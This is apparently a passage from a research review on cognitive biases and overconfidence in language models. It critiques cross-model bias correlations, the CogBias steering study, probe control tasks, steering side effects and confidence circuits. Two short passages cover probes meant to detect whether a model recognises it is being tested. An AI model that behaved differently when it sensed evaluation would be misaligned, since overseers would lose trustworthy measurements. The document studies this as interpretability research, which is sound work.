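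Malberg and colleagues scored 20 models on 30 biases, and these scores are the obvious data for testing the bias labels. The test would be to check which biases rise and fall together across models, but Malberg and colleagues clustered the models instead. They found that some models from the same family were similar, as were some of similar size, such as the two smallest Llama models.

Twenty models are too few to show whether the 30 biases have common causes. The models can differ from their average in at most 19 independent ways, so the table of correlations between biases has a rank of at most 19. At least 11 of the biases can therefore be calculated exactly from the others, even if all 30 have different causes. Noise in the individual scores is not the main problem, because each average rests on about a thousand tests.

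Individual correlations between biases are also weak evidence. With 20 models, a correlation must exceed about .44 to differ reliably from zero, and a measured correlation of .50 is compatible with a true value from about .07 to .77. The 30 biases form 435 pairs, so about 22 would pass the .44 threshold by chance even if no two biases were related.

In Teovanović and colleagues' study of students, the correlations between biases were all below .20. If correlations between models' biases are equally weak, a study of 20 models will miss nearly all of them. A correlation of .20 would need a sample of about 100 models to reach statistical significance.

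Those 100 models would also have to be independent, and models often aren't. Malberg and colleagues' 20 models come from eight developers, who tend to reuse training data and methods. If all the models from each developer behaved identically, there would be only eight independent cases, and the threshold would rise to .71. The true threshold must lie between .44 and .71.

Studies of ability have the same weakness. OpenAI and Cohere developed 17 of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed. The leaderboard that Kearns used has thousands of models but only 64 architectures, because many people upload their own versions of the same few models. Contreras's Verbosity factor changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models.

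The correlation between anchoring and framing shows how fragile the results can be. In the averages that Malberg and colleagues published, it is about .5, just above the threshold, but it falls to about zero without two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and WizardLM-2 7B, which score low on both biases. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a single tendency, such as giving too much weight to the wording of a prompt, lies behind both.

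Those two models aren't necessarily more rational than the rest, either. Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, and Malberg and colleagues doubt that its answers reflect good reasoning. A model that can't follow the question may be unaffected by the anchor only because it can't follow that either. A correlation that depends on these two models can't establish a link between the biases, though leaving them out after seeing the results doesn't establish that the biases are unrelated.

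Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models for eight biases, which is a much better ratio of models to biases and would lower the threshold to about .29. However, larger models tended to give fewer biased answers, so differences in size could make the eight scores correlate, as they do with abilities. The scenarios also lacked unbiased versions for comparison, so some of the shared variation might reflect how well models handle the questions in general.

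### Beliefs and preferences

Comparing models can still be useful when researchers choose them to differ in a known way. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. All 12 models answered 16 questions from the psychology of decision-making 100 times each.

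Ten of the questions were about beliefs and had answers that follow from statistics or known facts. They tested for anchoring, base-rate neglect and overprecision, among other biases. The other six were about preferences, such as how a person weighs gains against losses. One of these has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of winning another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second, so the wording changes their choice.

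Larger and newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, compared with five for its smaller version and two for its predecessor. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models were less rational. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, compared with three for its smaller version and one for its predecessor. Across all four families, larger models were significantly less likely to give rational answers about preferences. They also gave more human-like answers, but that increase was not statistically significant. A 2026 version by Bini and colleagues reports the same contrast between beliefs and preferences.

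The families differed in a similar way. Llama models were 25 percentage points less likely than GPT models to be rational about beliefs, but about the same on preferences. Gemini models were 23 points less likely to be rational about preferences, but about the same on beliefs. This is weak evidence because each family had only three models, but a single general tendency towards bias would not easily explain the pattern.

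So "cognitive bias" seems to cover at least two groups of failures that respond differently to scale. Bini and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that larger models have learned more statistics, which helps with beliefs, while training on human feedback passes on human preferences. Larger models may also have memorized the right answers, since most of the questions come from classic studies.

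Another possible explanation for part of the split is that only one set of questions has correct answers. Anyone who ignores a base rate will misjudge the odds, but liking risk isn't irrational if you are consistent. In the question about gains and losses, Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational only if the model chose the certain amount both times. They classified gambling both times as "other", although that is also consistent.

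The belief questions may not belong together either, which would make even "biased beliefs" a rather broad label. In another experiment, models saw a graph of a series in which each value depended partly on the one before, and forecast later values. People usually assume that a high or low value will last longer than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake when forecasting the next value, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about right. But these three models also made the mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. They made it for the next value too once the researchers told them more about how the series worked, although that information has no such effect on people.

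All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers haven't published the sizes of most of them. The details may well differ for current models. Kraishan's results also show that newer models can respond to framing in the opposite direction from people, so models won't necessarily keep becoming more human-like in their preferences.

### From differences between models to causes inside one

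A factor describes how models differ from each other, and it need not match any mechanism inside one of them. Developers who spend more on training may improve both a model's arithmetic and its resistance to anchors, through separate changes. The two scores would then be highly correlated across models, but damaging the part of a model that does arithmetic would not change its response to anchors.

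In one of Bini and colleagues' results, differences between models are a poor guide to what happens within them. Larger models were more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences. But there was no sign of this trade-off when the researchers told models to think like a rational investor. The share of rational answers rose by about 4 points for preferences and 3 for beliefs, though the increase for beliefs is less certain.

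Conversely, a mechanism that affects all models about equally creates no correlation between their scores, as is also true of people. This may be a bigger problem for models, because nearly all of them have the same basic design and learn from similar text.

Models with equal scores can also fail in different ways. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of working memory in which a model has to find tokens hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time. A model loses points if it reopens a box it has already found empty or names a box that doesn't exist. When the boxes appeared in images, the stronger models' mistakes were mostly reopening empty boxes, which suggests that they lost track of what they had done. Weaker models more often named boxes that didn't exist or gave replies that contained no valid choice, and seem to have had trouble reading the image or following the instructions.

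Help with reading the image might raise the weaker models' scores a lot and the stronger models' scores only a little. Someone who ran a factor analysis on the total scores alone would label both failures low "spatial working memory", because that is the name of the human test. The researchers could tell the failures apart only because they recorded each wrong move.

Correlations across models are more useful for ruling out a label than for confirming one. If two good tests of overconfidence gave unrelated scores across a hundred varied models, the tests would probably not be measuring the same thing, unless the models barely differed in overconfidence. If the scores were correlated, the cause could still be model size, release date, a developer's habits or a shared test format, and researchers would need experiments within a single model to find out.

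## What a separate direction inside a model shows

When researchers find a direction for a bias inside one model, they can change it and watch how the answers change, which correlations across models don't allow. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CogBias* with four families of bias in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They report that the models encode the biases as identifiable directions and that steering against those directions makes the models less biased, but their control experiments support a much weaker conclusion.

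### Four families and two clusters

Each family has its own test material and its own definition of a biased answer. The Judgment tests come from Malberg and colleagues, and the Social tests from BBQ. The last two columns average the results for Llama and Qwen.

| Family | Test material | What counts as biased | Probe accuracy | Drop in bias score under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Management scenarios | Answer moves after a misleading detail | 99.8% | 27.9% |
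| Information processing | Comparisons of two AI replies | Choice depends on which reply comes first | 98.2% | 28.4% |
| Social | Ambiguous stories about people from different groups | Names someone when the story leaves the question open | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Response | Opinion-survey questions | Favours the first option | 99.2% | 26.0% |

To find the directions, Huang and colleagues added one of two pieces of advice to each task. For the survey questions, one version told the model that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and the other told it to ignore the order. The researchers recorded the activations, h, at the last token of each prompt in all 80 layers of the model. For each layer they computed

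v = average h with encouraging advice − average h with discouraging advice

They then scaled v to a length of 1 and subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

steered h = h − α × v

where α sets the strength. Probes trained on the same kind of activations identified which advice a new prompt contained 97.8 per cent of the time on average. At the best settings, steering lowered the bias scores by 26 to 32 per cent.

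Huang and colleagues also argue that the families fall into two clusters. The first contains Judgment and information processing. Instructions to avoid bias made Judgment answers slightly worse and barely affected information processing, and both families needed strong steering. In the second cluster, such instructions helped with Social questions and greatly reduced the preference for first options in surveys, and gentler steering was enough. They compare the first cluster to the fast, automatic errors of human intuition, and attribute the second to shallower habits that models pick up when developers train them as assistants. If they are right, the usual bias names are too narrow, but two broader categories correspond to something inside the models.

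### What the probes detected

The first probes in the study were even more accurate, at over 99 per cent, but they had only learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared at the start of the unbiased prompts and not the biased ones. Huang and colleagues noticed the problem because the probes were almost perfect even in the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. The probes had passed a standard check in which researchers shuffle the labels and confirm that accuracy drops to chance. That check can show that the two sets of prompts differ, but it can't identify which difference the probes are detecting.

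The new design removes this shortcut by putting advice in both prompts. But the wording still differs, and a probe may succeed by detecting a phrase such as "do not reliably". The warning sign from the first experiment also remains. The new Judgment probes averaged 99.8 per cent accuracy across the 80 layers, so no layer, including the first, can have been below about 86 per cent.

Even a probe that detected the meaning of the advice would only separate prompts that encourage a mental shortcut from prompts that discourage it. It would not detect bias, because a model can represent the advice to ignore the order of the options and still pick the first one. To find a direction for the bias itself, researchers would have to keep the advice the same and compare cases where the model made the biased choice with cases where it didn't.

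One of the study's results suggests that the difference matters. Huang and colleagues also applied the probes to each token as the models wrote their answers. The probe had been almost perfect at identifying from the prompts which advice Llama had received, but on Llama's survey answers it scored .52, where guessing scores .50.

The accuracy figures don't show that the four families are separate, either. Each probe only has to distinguish two versions of one family's prompts, not one family from another. All four probes might rely on the same feature, such as whether the advice is approving or sceptical. Researchers could test this by applying the Judgment probe to the Social prompts.

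A direction can also depend heavily on how researchers word the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions that are supposed to reflect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, then put the same tasks into all 36 combinations.

Researchers often compare directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In ten open models with up to 7 billion parameters, two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine of .9995. Two directions built from different wordings had a cosine of .37, which means they were about 68 degrees apart.

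The wording also changed the conclusions about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, one wording made larger models look more aware of being tested (a correlation of .94 with size). Changing only the description of ordinary use made larger models look less aware (−.82). Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine pairs of wordings, even on favourable assumptions. CogBias lists one pair of advice texts for each family, so its directions may reflect those texts as much as the biases.

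### Random directions worked almost as well

Steering can test whether the learned directions matter, wherever they came from. Huang and colleagues compared them with 100 random directions of the same length. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of .120 across the eight combinations of model and family, and the random directions lowered it by .113. The random directions did better in three combinations.

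Huang and colleagues call the learned directions' advantage systematic and put it at 1.6 per cent overall, which doesn't quite match these averages. The advantage was not statistically significant in any of the eight combinations, but the test was not very sensitive. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about .02, so a learned direction would have had to beat the random average by about .04, a third of the whole effect, to reach significance. The learned directions may therefore have a small advantage that is specific to bias, but most of the reduction has some other cause.

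Huang and colleagues also steered each family with the directions for the other three. This lowered the bias score by .13 on average, compared with .14 for a family's own direction, a difference well within chance (p = .61). They suggest that either the directions reflect something common to all the biases or any large enough disturbance lowers the scores. The second interpretation is more likely because random directions, which have no connection with bias, had nearly the same effect.

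The scoring could easily produce this effect. A model that picks the first option 77 per cent of the time, when chance would give 37 per cent, will look less biased if a disturbance makes its choices more random. On the Social questions, a garbled reply that names nobody doesn't count as biased. In a preliminary experiment, steering strengths between 3 and 8 eliminated all measured bias in every family. But at a strength of 0.5, accuracy on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" had fallen from 100 to 6.7 per cent, so the loss of measured bias at higher strengths doesn't show that steering cured the model of biases such as anchoring.

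The claim that steering leaves Llama's abilities almost intact needs the same caution. Huang and colleagues measured those abilities on 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5 to 9 per cent. The larger reductions came at strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Even in the benchmark tests, steering Qwen on Judgment and Information Processing required strengths of about 2, and its scores fell by an average of 19 and 11 percentage points respectively.

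Random directions can have small effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, at strengths where the models still wrote normal text. Random directions changed the average score for a behaviour by about .007 on a four-point scale, whereas a typical reliable side effect of a learned direction was .20 to .25. Steering can therefore have specific effects, but the CogBias experiments don't demonstrate them.

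### Families that are also formats

Each family in CogBias has one source of test material and one scoring rule, so any difference between families may come from a difference in format. Campbell and Fiske raised this objection to single-method tests.

The two clusters are especially hard to interpret. The Information processing and Response tests both measure choosing an option because of its position, yet they fall into different clusters. Steering may affect them differently because the information-processing test involves judging which of two AI replies is better, while the Response test involves giving opinions. The advice used to find the information-processing direction is about vivid and memorable events, but the test measures a preference for whichever reply comes first.

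The strengths that define the clusters are also uncertain. In three of the four results for Judgment and information processing, the best strength was 3.0, the highest Huang and colleagues tried in the main experiment. For Qwen, they also steered these two families in a different layer from the other two, and a step of the same length can disturb one layer much more than another. When they required the models to keep at least half their accuracy on simple questions, the best strength for Llama was 0.1 in all four families, and the split remained only in Qwen.

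The family names also cover more than the tests do. Huang and colleagues place overconfidence in the Social family and sycophancy in the Response family, but they measure the Social family through stereotypes and the Response family through a preference for first options. Their results therefore don't show whether overconfidence or sycophancy has a direction.

### Cosines between two models

Huang and colleagues found that the directions in Llama and Qwen had an average cosine similarity of only .01. But bias scores fell in similar ways in the two models as steering became stronger, with a correlation of .62. They conclude that the models organise the biases similarly but represent them differently.

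A cosine near zero is what anyone should expect here, even if the two models represent a bias in the same way, because each model has its own coordinates. Both models have lists of 8,192 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in a space of d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of

1 / √d = 1 / √8,192 = .011

The average of .01 is therefore about one standard deviation from zero. The cosines for three of the families were between −.003 and .006. The fourth, for Judgment, was .039, or about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, which is more than this calculation predicts. But the calculation assumes that directions spread evenly over all 8,192 coordinates. If a few coordinates dominate, chance cosines will be larger.

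The similar response to steering isn't surprising either. If any strong disturbance lowers the scores, scores in both models will fall as steering strength rises, so the two sets of results will be correlated.

A fair comparison has to translate between the two sets of coordinates first. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers run the same neutral text through models A and B and fit a map

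activation in B ≈ M × activation in A + b

where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. They multiply a steering direction from A by M before using it in B. The map never sees text about the concept, so the translated direction can work only if the two models encode the concept in corresponding ways. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that directions translated by a rotation kept much of the effect of directions found in the target model itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) likewise finds that different models' representations agree approximately once one of them has undergone a rotation. Huang and colleagues used no such map, so their cosines, and the failure of Llama's probes on Qwen, leave open whether the two models share a mechanism.

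Cosines within one model avoid the problem of coordinates, but they are still a poor guide to mechanisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with some simple algebra. For small steps, adding v to the activations changes the output by roughly J × v, where J is a matrix that summarises the effect of the later layers. If the later layers ignore some other direction u, then J × u = 0, and

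J × (v + u) = J × v

So v and v + u have the same effect although they point in different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath also built two sentiment directions for Llama-3.1-8B by different methods. The cosine between the directions was −.54, but they produced texts with similar sentiment. That experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because the texts would also be similar if neither direction had much effect.

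### Better tests for probes

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) as a way to test what a probe has learned. The researcher trains a second probe of the same type on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only through its own capacity to fit data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the difference in accuracy between the two probes. If the first probe scores 98 per cent on the real labels and the second scores 60 per cent on the arbitrary ones, the selectivity is 38 points.

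The most informative control tests for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes might succeed just by detecting how far a model has got in its written reasoning. It gives all activations from the same position one random label, so a control probe can succeed only by detecting position. In CogBias, the order-bias probe might be detecting the tone of the advice. To test this, researchers could write approving and sceptical advice about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the paper. If the probe separated those prompts too, it would be detecting approval rather than bias.

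Probes should also work on formats that were not in their training data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate test questions from ordinary requests. Devbunova then rewrote some ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions, and the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. A second probe, trained on test questions and ordinary requests in both formats, made this mistake 7.2 per cent of the time.

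The second probe is less dependent on format, but Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sets that supplied its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the sets. A harder test would leave one format out of training. In CogBias, the steering directions worked on new templates, but those templates came from the same datasets.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a model has no direction for a bias. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks help determine whether to trust a probe's success, but a failure is informative only if the probe could have detected a direction of realistic size.

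### A table of interventions and behaviours

A claim about mechanisms also needs steering experiments that measure more than the intended behaviour. Suppose a model gives overconfident answers to 40 per cent of a set of questions and avoids answering another 30 per cent. Researchers find a direction for each behaviour, subtract one at a time, and record the change in both rates in percentage points. They do the same with random directions of equal length. The table gives invented numbers for three possible results.

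| Case | Direction subtracted | Overconfident answers | Avoided questions | Score on a separate knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Overconfidence | −20 | +18 | −1 |
| Unified | Avoidance | +17 | −20 | 0 |
| Separable | Overconfidence | −20 | +2 | −1 |
| Separable | Avoidance | +1 | −20 | 0 |
| Mixed | Overconfidence | −20 | +10 | −1 |
| Mixed | Avoidance | +1 | −20 | 0 |
| All three | Random | −2 | +2 | −1 |

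In the unified case, each direction has a large effect on both behaviours, as if a single setting controlled how cautious the model is. In the separable case, each direction changes its own behaviour and affects the other no more than a random direction does, which is a double dissociation. In the mixed case, subtracting the overconfidence direction makes the model avoid more questions, but subtracting the avoidance direction doesn't change overconfidence. This might happen if the model's certainty were one of several influences on whether it answers, such as a check for harmful requests. The CogBias results fit none of these cases, because random directions had almost the same effect as the learned ones.

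In the unified case, the 17-point rise in overconfidence may not reflect a shared mechanism. If steering makes the model avoid 20 fewer questions in every hundred, the model answers 20 more. If it doesn't know the answers to those questions but writes in its usual assured tone, up to 20 more of its answers will be overconfident. Researchers can check for this by counting only the questions that the model answers both with and without steering.

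The separable case might reflect only a difference in vocabulary. One direction could suppress words such as "definitely" and the other phrases such as "I can't answer that". To rule this out, researchers need several measures of each behaviour, such as the percentages a model states and the bets it accepts, as well as its wording. They should also test each intervention at a range of strengths, since a mixed result can arise because one was stronger than the other.

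Ong and colleagues built such a table for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, refusal and admitting uncertainty. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a direction that reliably changed them. The researchers steered each of these at five strengths and had another model score the replies on all 67 behaviours, using about 128,000 replies per model. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant, so researchers can't assume that a behaviour will change only when they steer it directly.

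Steering tended to make replies more elaborate or more terse, and many behaviours changed along with this. This pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the table, and about half of the significant side effects remained when Ong and colleagues removed it. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation. Two behaviours may therefore look unified in a steering experiment because both directions make the model write at greater length or in more detail, even if the behaviours are largely independent in normal use.

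In many cases, steering towards one behaviour also changed a second, but steering towards the second either left the first unchanged or changed it in the opposite way. In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. The cosine between two directions can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever direction comes first. The best similarity measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects in these experiments.

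The scores call for some caution. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours that people checked. This matters more for fine distinctions, such as whether a reply is hedging or careful, than for large, obvious changes, such as those in length.

The pattern of effects can also depend on how researchers find the directions. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested two methods aimed at the same type of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One method reduced a second type of hallucination, and the other made it worse. A double dissociation that appears with only one method is therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms.

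Further training can connect two behaviours that were separable in an earlier version of a model. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen3.5-9B in which steering towards one behaviour never produced a second, at any layer or strength the researchers tried. After they fine-tuned the model in a way that linked the two, the same kind of steering did produce the second behaviour.

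## Whether overconfidence is one mechanism

When the model in the treaty example replies that the year is definitely 1874, it could be overconfident in four ways. It may have given too high a probability to the tokens that make up "1874". It may say it is 95 per cent sure if the user asks. It wrote "definitely" when "possibly" would have been more accurate. And it answered when it could have said that it didn't know.

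Researchers use the term overconfidence for four things they measure separately in language models, which are token probability, stated confidence, wording and the decision to answer. These are places where too much certainty can appear, whereas Moore and Healy's categories of overestimation, overplacement and overprecision describe what a person is too sure of. If one mechanism causes overconfidence in all four, changing it should change them all.

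The four measures don't always agree. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and told it to give a confidence percentage with each answer. The model got 57 per cent right but stated near-maximum confidence 98 per cent of the time.

Cacioli then compared how well different measures of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score .50. The model's stated percentages scored .55. A measure of how strongly its probabilities favoured one first token scored .70. Gemma's token probabilities therefore contained information about its errors that was mostly missing from its stated percentages.

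### Calibration and discrimination

Cacioli's score measures discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and add up

share of answers in the group × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

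Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It says it is 95 per cent sure of 60 answers, of which 36 (60 per cent) are right, and 55 per cent sure of the other 40, of which 20 (50 per cent) are right. Its calibration error is

.60 × |.60 − .95| + .40 × |.50 − .55| = .21 + .02 = .23

A model can have zero calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to trust. This model got 56 answers right in total, so its calibration error would have been zero if it had said "56 per cent" every time. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination between right and wrong answers raise it.

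### A circuit behind stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise stated confidence in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model first answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

Whenever the answer was wrong, Zhao and colleagues ran the second step again with the true answer in place of the model's own. For example, Qwen said that Henry Feilden was an architect, so they changed "architect" to "politician" and kept the rest of the prompt the same. In some cases, this change made the model much less confident. They searched these cases for the components responsible for the original high confidence.

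To do this they needed a measure of confidence that changes smoothly. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers computed

signal = average logit of high ratings − average logit of low ratings

using six high ratings from 70 to 99 and six low ones from 0 to 30. Subtracting the low ratings guards against a misleading result. An intervention that merely damaged the model might lower the logits of the high ratings, but a real loss of confidence should also raise those of the low ones. Changes in this signal correlated .82 with changes in stated confidence in Qwen and .73 in Llama.

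The researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the signal, and kept the top 3,000 in each model, of about 528,000 in Qwen and 693,000 in Llama. Removing those connections cut the signal by 74 to 79 per cent on two sets of open-ended questions. The circuit was similar across subjects and formats. One dataset, PopQA, contains about 14,000 factual questions. Of the ten components that mattered most on it, eight in Qwen and seven in Llama were also in the top ten on both other datasets, one of which was multiple choice.

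Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components, subtracting the same vector from each component's output on every question. Qwen's calibration error on PopQA fell from .492 to .111, and its Brier score from .430 to .130. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from .647 to .068. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where Qwen2.5-3B improved only from .281 to .188.

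The most impressive calibration figures are partly misleading. In Llama, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the calibration error on PopQA from .063 to .020 but worsened the Brier score from .146 to .161. Since calibration improved, Llama's confidence must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stronger setting seems to have lowered its confidence generally without helping it pick out its errors. A low calibration error also doesn't require any change inside the model. A standard method that only adjusts the stated confidence, using questions with known answers, reached .008 on the same task. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and offer the steering results mainly as further evidence that the circuit has a causal role.

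That evidence is reasonably good, although it includes no comparison with random directions, which did nearly as well as the learned ones in CogBias. But replacing several of Llama's early components one at a time had no effect on the signal, so not every disturbance lowers it. The circuit also stayed largely the same across three rewordings of the confidence question, with six to eight of the top ten components recurring. All the versions asked for a number, so this is evidence of a mechanism for stated confidence. It is unknown whether that mechanism also affects the model's wording or its decision to answer.

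### Is the fault in judging or in reporting?

A model could state too much confidence because it misjudges its answers, or because it judges them fairly well but reports that judgement badly. Zhao and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their main evidence comes from comparing two kinds of substituted answer. Substituting the true answer lowered the signal by 8.5 on average, and substituting a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest" for Feilden's occupation, lowered it by 7.7. Both substitutions led to the same ten components. The circuit therefore responds to which answer the model has given, and hardly at all to whether that answer is true. It also shares only three of its top ten components with the circuit that retrieves the answer.

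Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose their cases. They searched for the circuit only where the true answer had lowered confidence, so they were unlikely to find one that raised confidence in true answers. When they repeated the search on cases where the true answer had raised confidence, they found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. Qwen therefore sometimes responds to the truth through other parts of the network.

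A more basic difficulty is that the substitutions can't separate bad judgement from bad reporting. Someone who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will be less confident in "Canberra" than in "Sydney", and would be about equally doubtful of "Melbourne". They are accurately reporting a false belief. A model that really took Feilden for an architect would behave in the same way. To tell bad reporting from bad judgement, researchers need evidence that the model has better information about its errors than it reports.

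Some small models' activations predict whether their answers are right better than their stated confidence does. In Cacioli's experiment, probes on Gemma's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of up to .84, compared with .55 for the stated percentages. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found something similar in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its answer, a probe's prediction correlated at .80 with how often the model would get the question right over 50 attempts.

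Miao and Ungar argue that accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions, because the cosine between the two was below .04. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, for the same reasons as with CogBias, and this one also changed with the prompt. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the cosine between two comparable directions was .26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine was as low as −.63.

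Miao and Ungar's steering experiment is more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues had applied the same correction to every question, but Miao and Ungar used the probe's estimate to set the strength for each one. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from .360 to .107 in Qwen and from .351 to .033 in Mistral-7B. The activations must therefore contain usable information about accuracy, and researchers can change the model's stated confidence to match it. It is less clear whether the model itself could have used that information, because the probe was trained to extract it using thousands of marked answers.

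Cacioli trained Gemma to state its confidence, using examples that paired each question with a confidence level based on how many of ten attempts Gemma had got right. Afterwards its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of .77, while training on shuffled confidence levels left the score at chance. But Gemma now almost always stated either 5 or 95 per cent, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. This was also a second attempt. The version Cacioli had registered in advance failed because it left out nearly all the questions that called for low confidence.

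The reporting fault may be smaller in larger models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B also answered trivia questions. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of .71, close to the .75 for its token probabilities. The larger model was prompted differently from Cacioli's, choosing among ten phrases such as "almost certain", so size may not be the only reason. Still, the result shows that a model's stated confidence can be nearly as informative about its errors as its token probabilities.

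### When a model forms its confidence

In that study, Kumaran and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when a model's stated confidence arises. The model might work it out only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and retrieve the result later.

The researchers focused on the line break right after the answer. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations there can't reflect a request for confidence that comes later in the prompt. When they copied these activations from a question Gemma answered with low confidence into one it answered with high confidence, its stated confidence fell, and copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the line break seems to hold information about confidence and not just about the particular answer.

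Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the final token, where the model produces its rating, from drawing on other parts of the prompt. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21 per cent. Both findings fit the idea that the model stores its confidence and retrieves it later. However, most ratings did not change, and the effect appeared only with a short prompt that left few other routes for the information. The researchers call stored confidence the dominant pathway, but not the only one. They found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers.

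Activations at the line break explained 38 per cent of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, while its token probabilities explained 10 per cent, so the model stores more than those probabilities. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model selects what to write, had no effect on the later confidence rating. A method that corrected Gemma's token probabilities might therefore not change its stated confidence.

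### Certainty as the default

A model can express how confident it is with a number, through its wording or by abstaining. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared all three in Qwen3-4B, using 450 short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. In the matching story, the pencil isn't in the red box either, so it must be in the blue one.

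Because the answer follows from the story, a mistake can't come from a false belief about the world, as it could with Feilden's occupation. The researchers gave the model three ways to show uncertainty: using a word such as "might", saying "I don't know", or giving a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 300 uncertain stories, it expressed unwarranted certainty 14 per cent of the time in its wording, 27 per cent when it could abstain, and 80 per cent when it gave a score.

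These percentages aren't strictly comparable. A score of 4 counted as uncertain, which makes the numerical result look even worse, but the prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question". A model could defensibly choose 5 if it was certain that the story didn't settle the matter, so some of the 80 per cent may reflect an ambiguous question.

The researchers examined the model's computation with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's computation as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in either the certain or the uncertain stories and that also pushed the next word towards "is" or "might". A small group of features specific to the uncertain stories supplied most of the push towards "might". Features specific to the certain stories contributed almost nothing to "is",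 which depended on a broad set of features active in both kinds of story.

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and uncertainty an override. If the override is too weak, the model gives an assertive answer. When they suppressed the top 20 uncertainty features to test this, the model stopped hedging altogether in stories where it had almost always hedged correctly. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on its certain answers, and neither did suppressing random ones.

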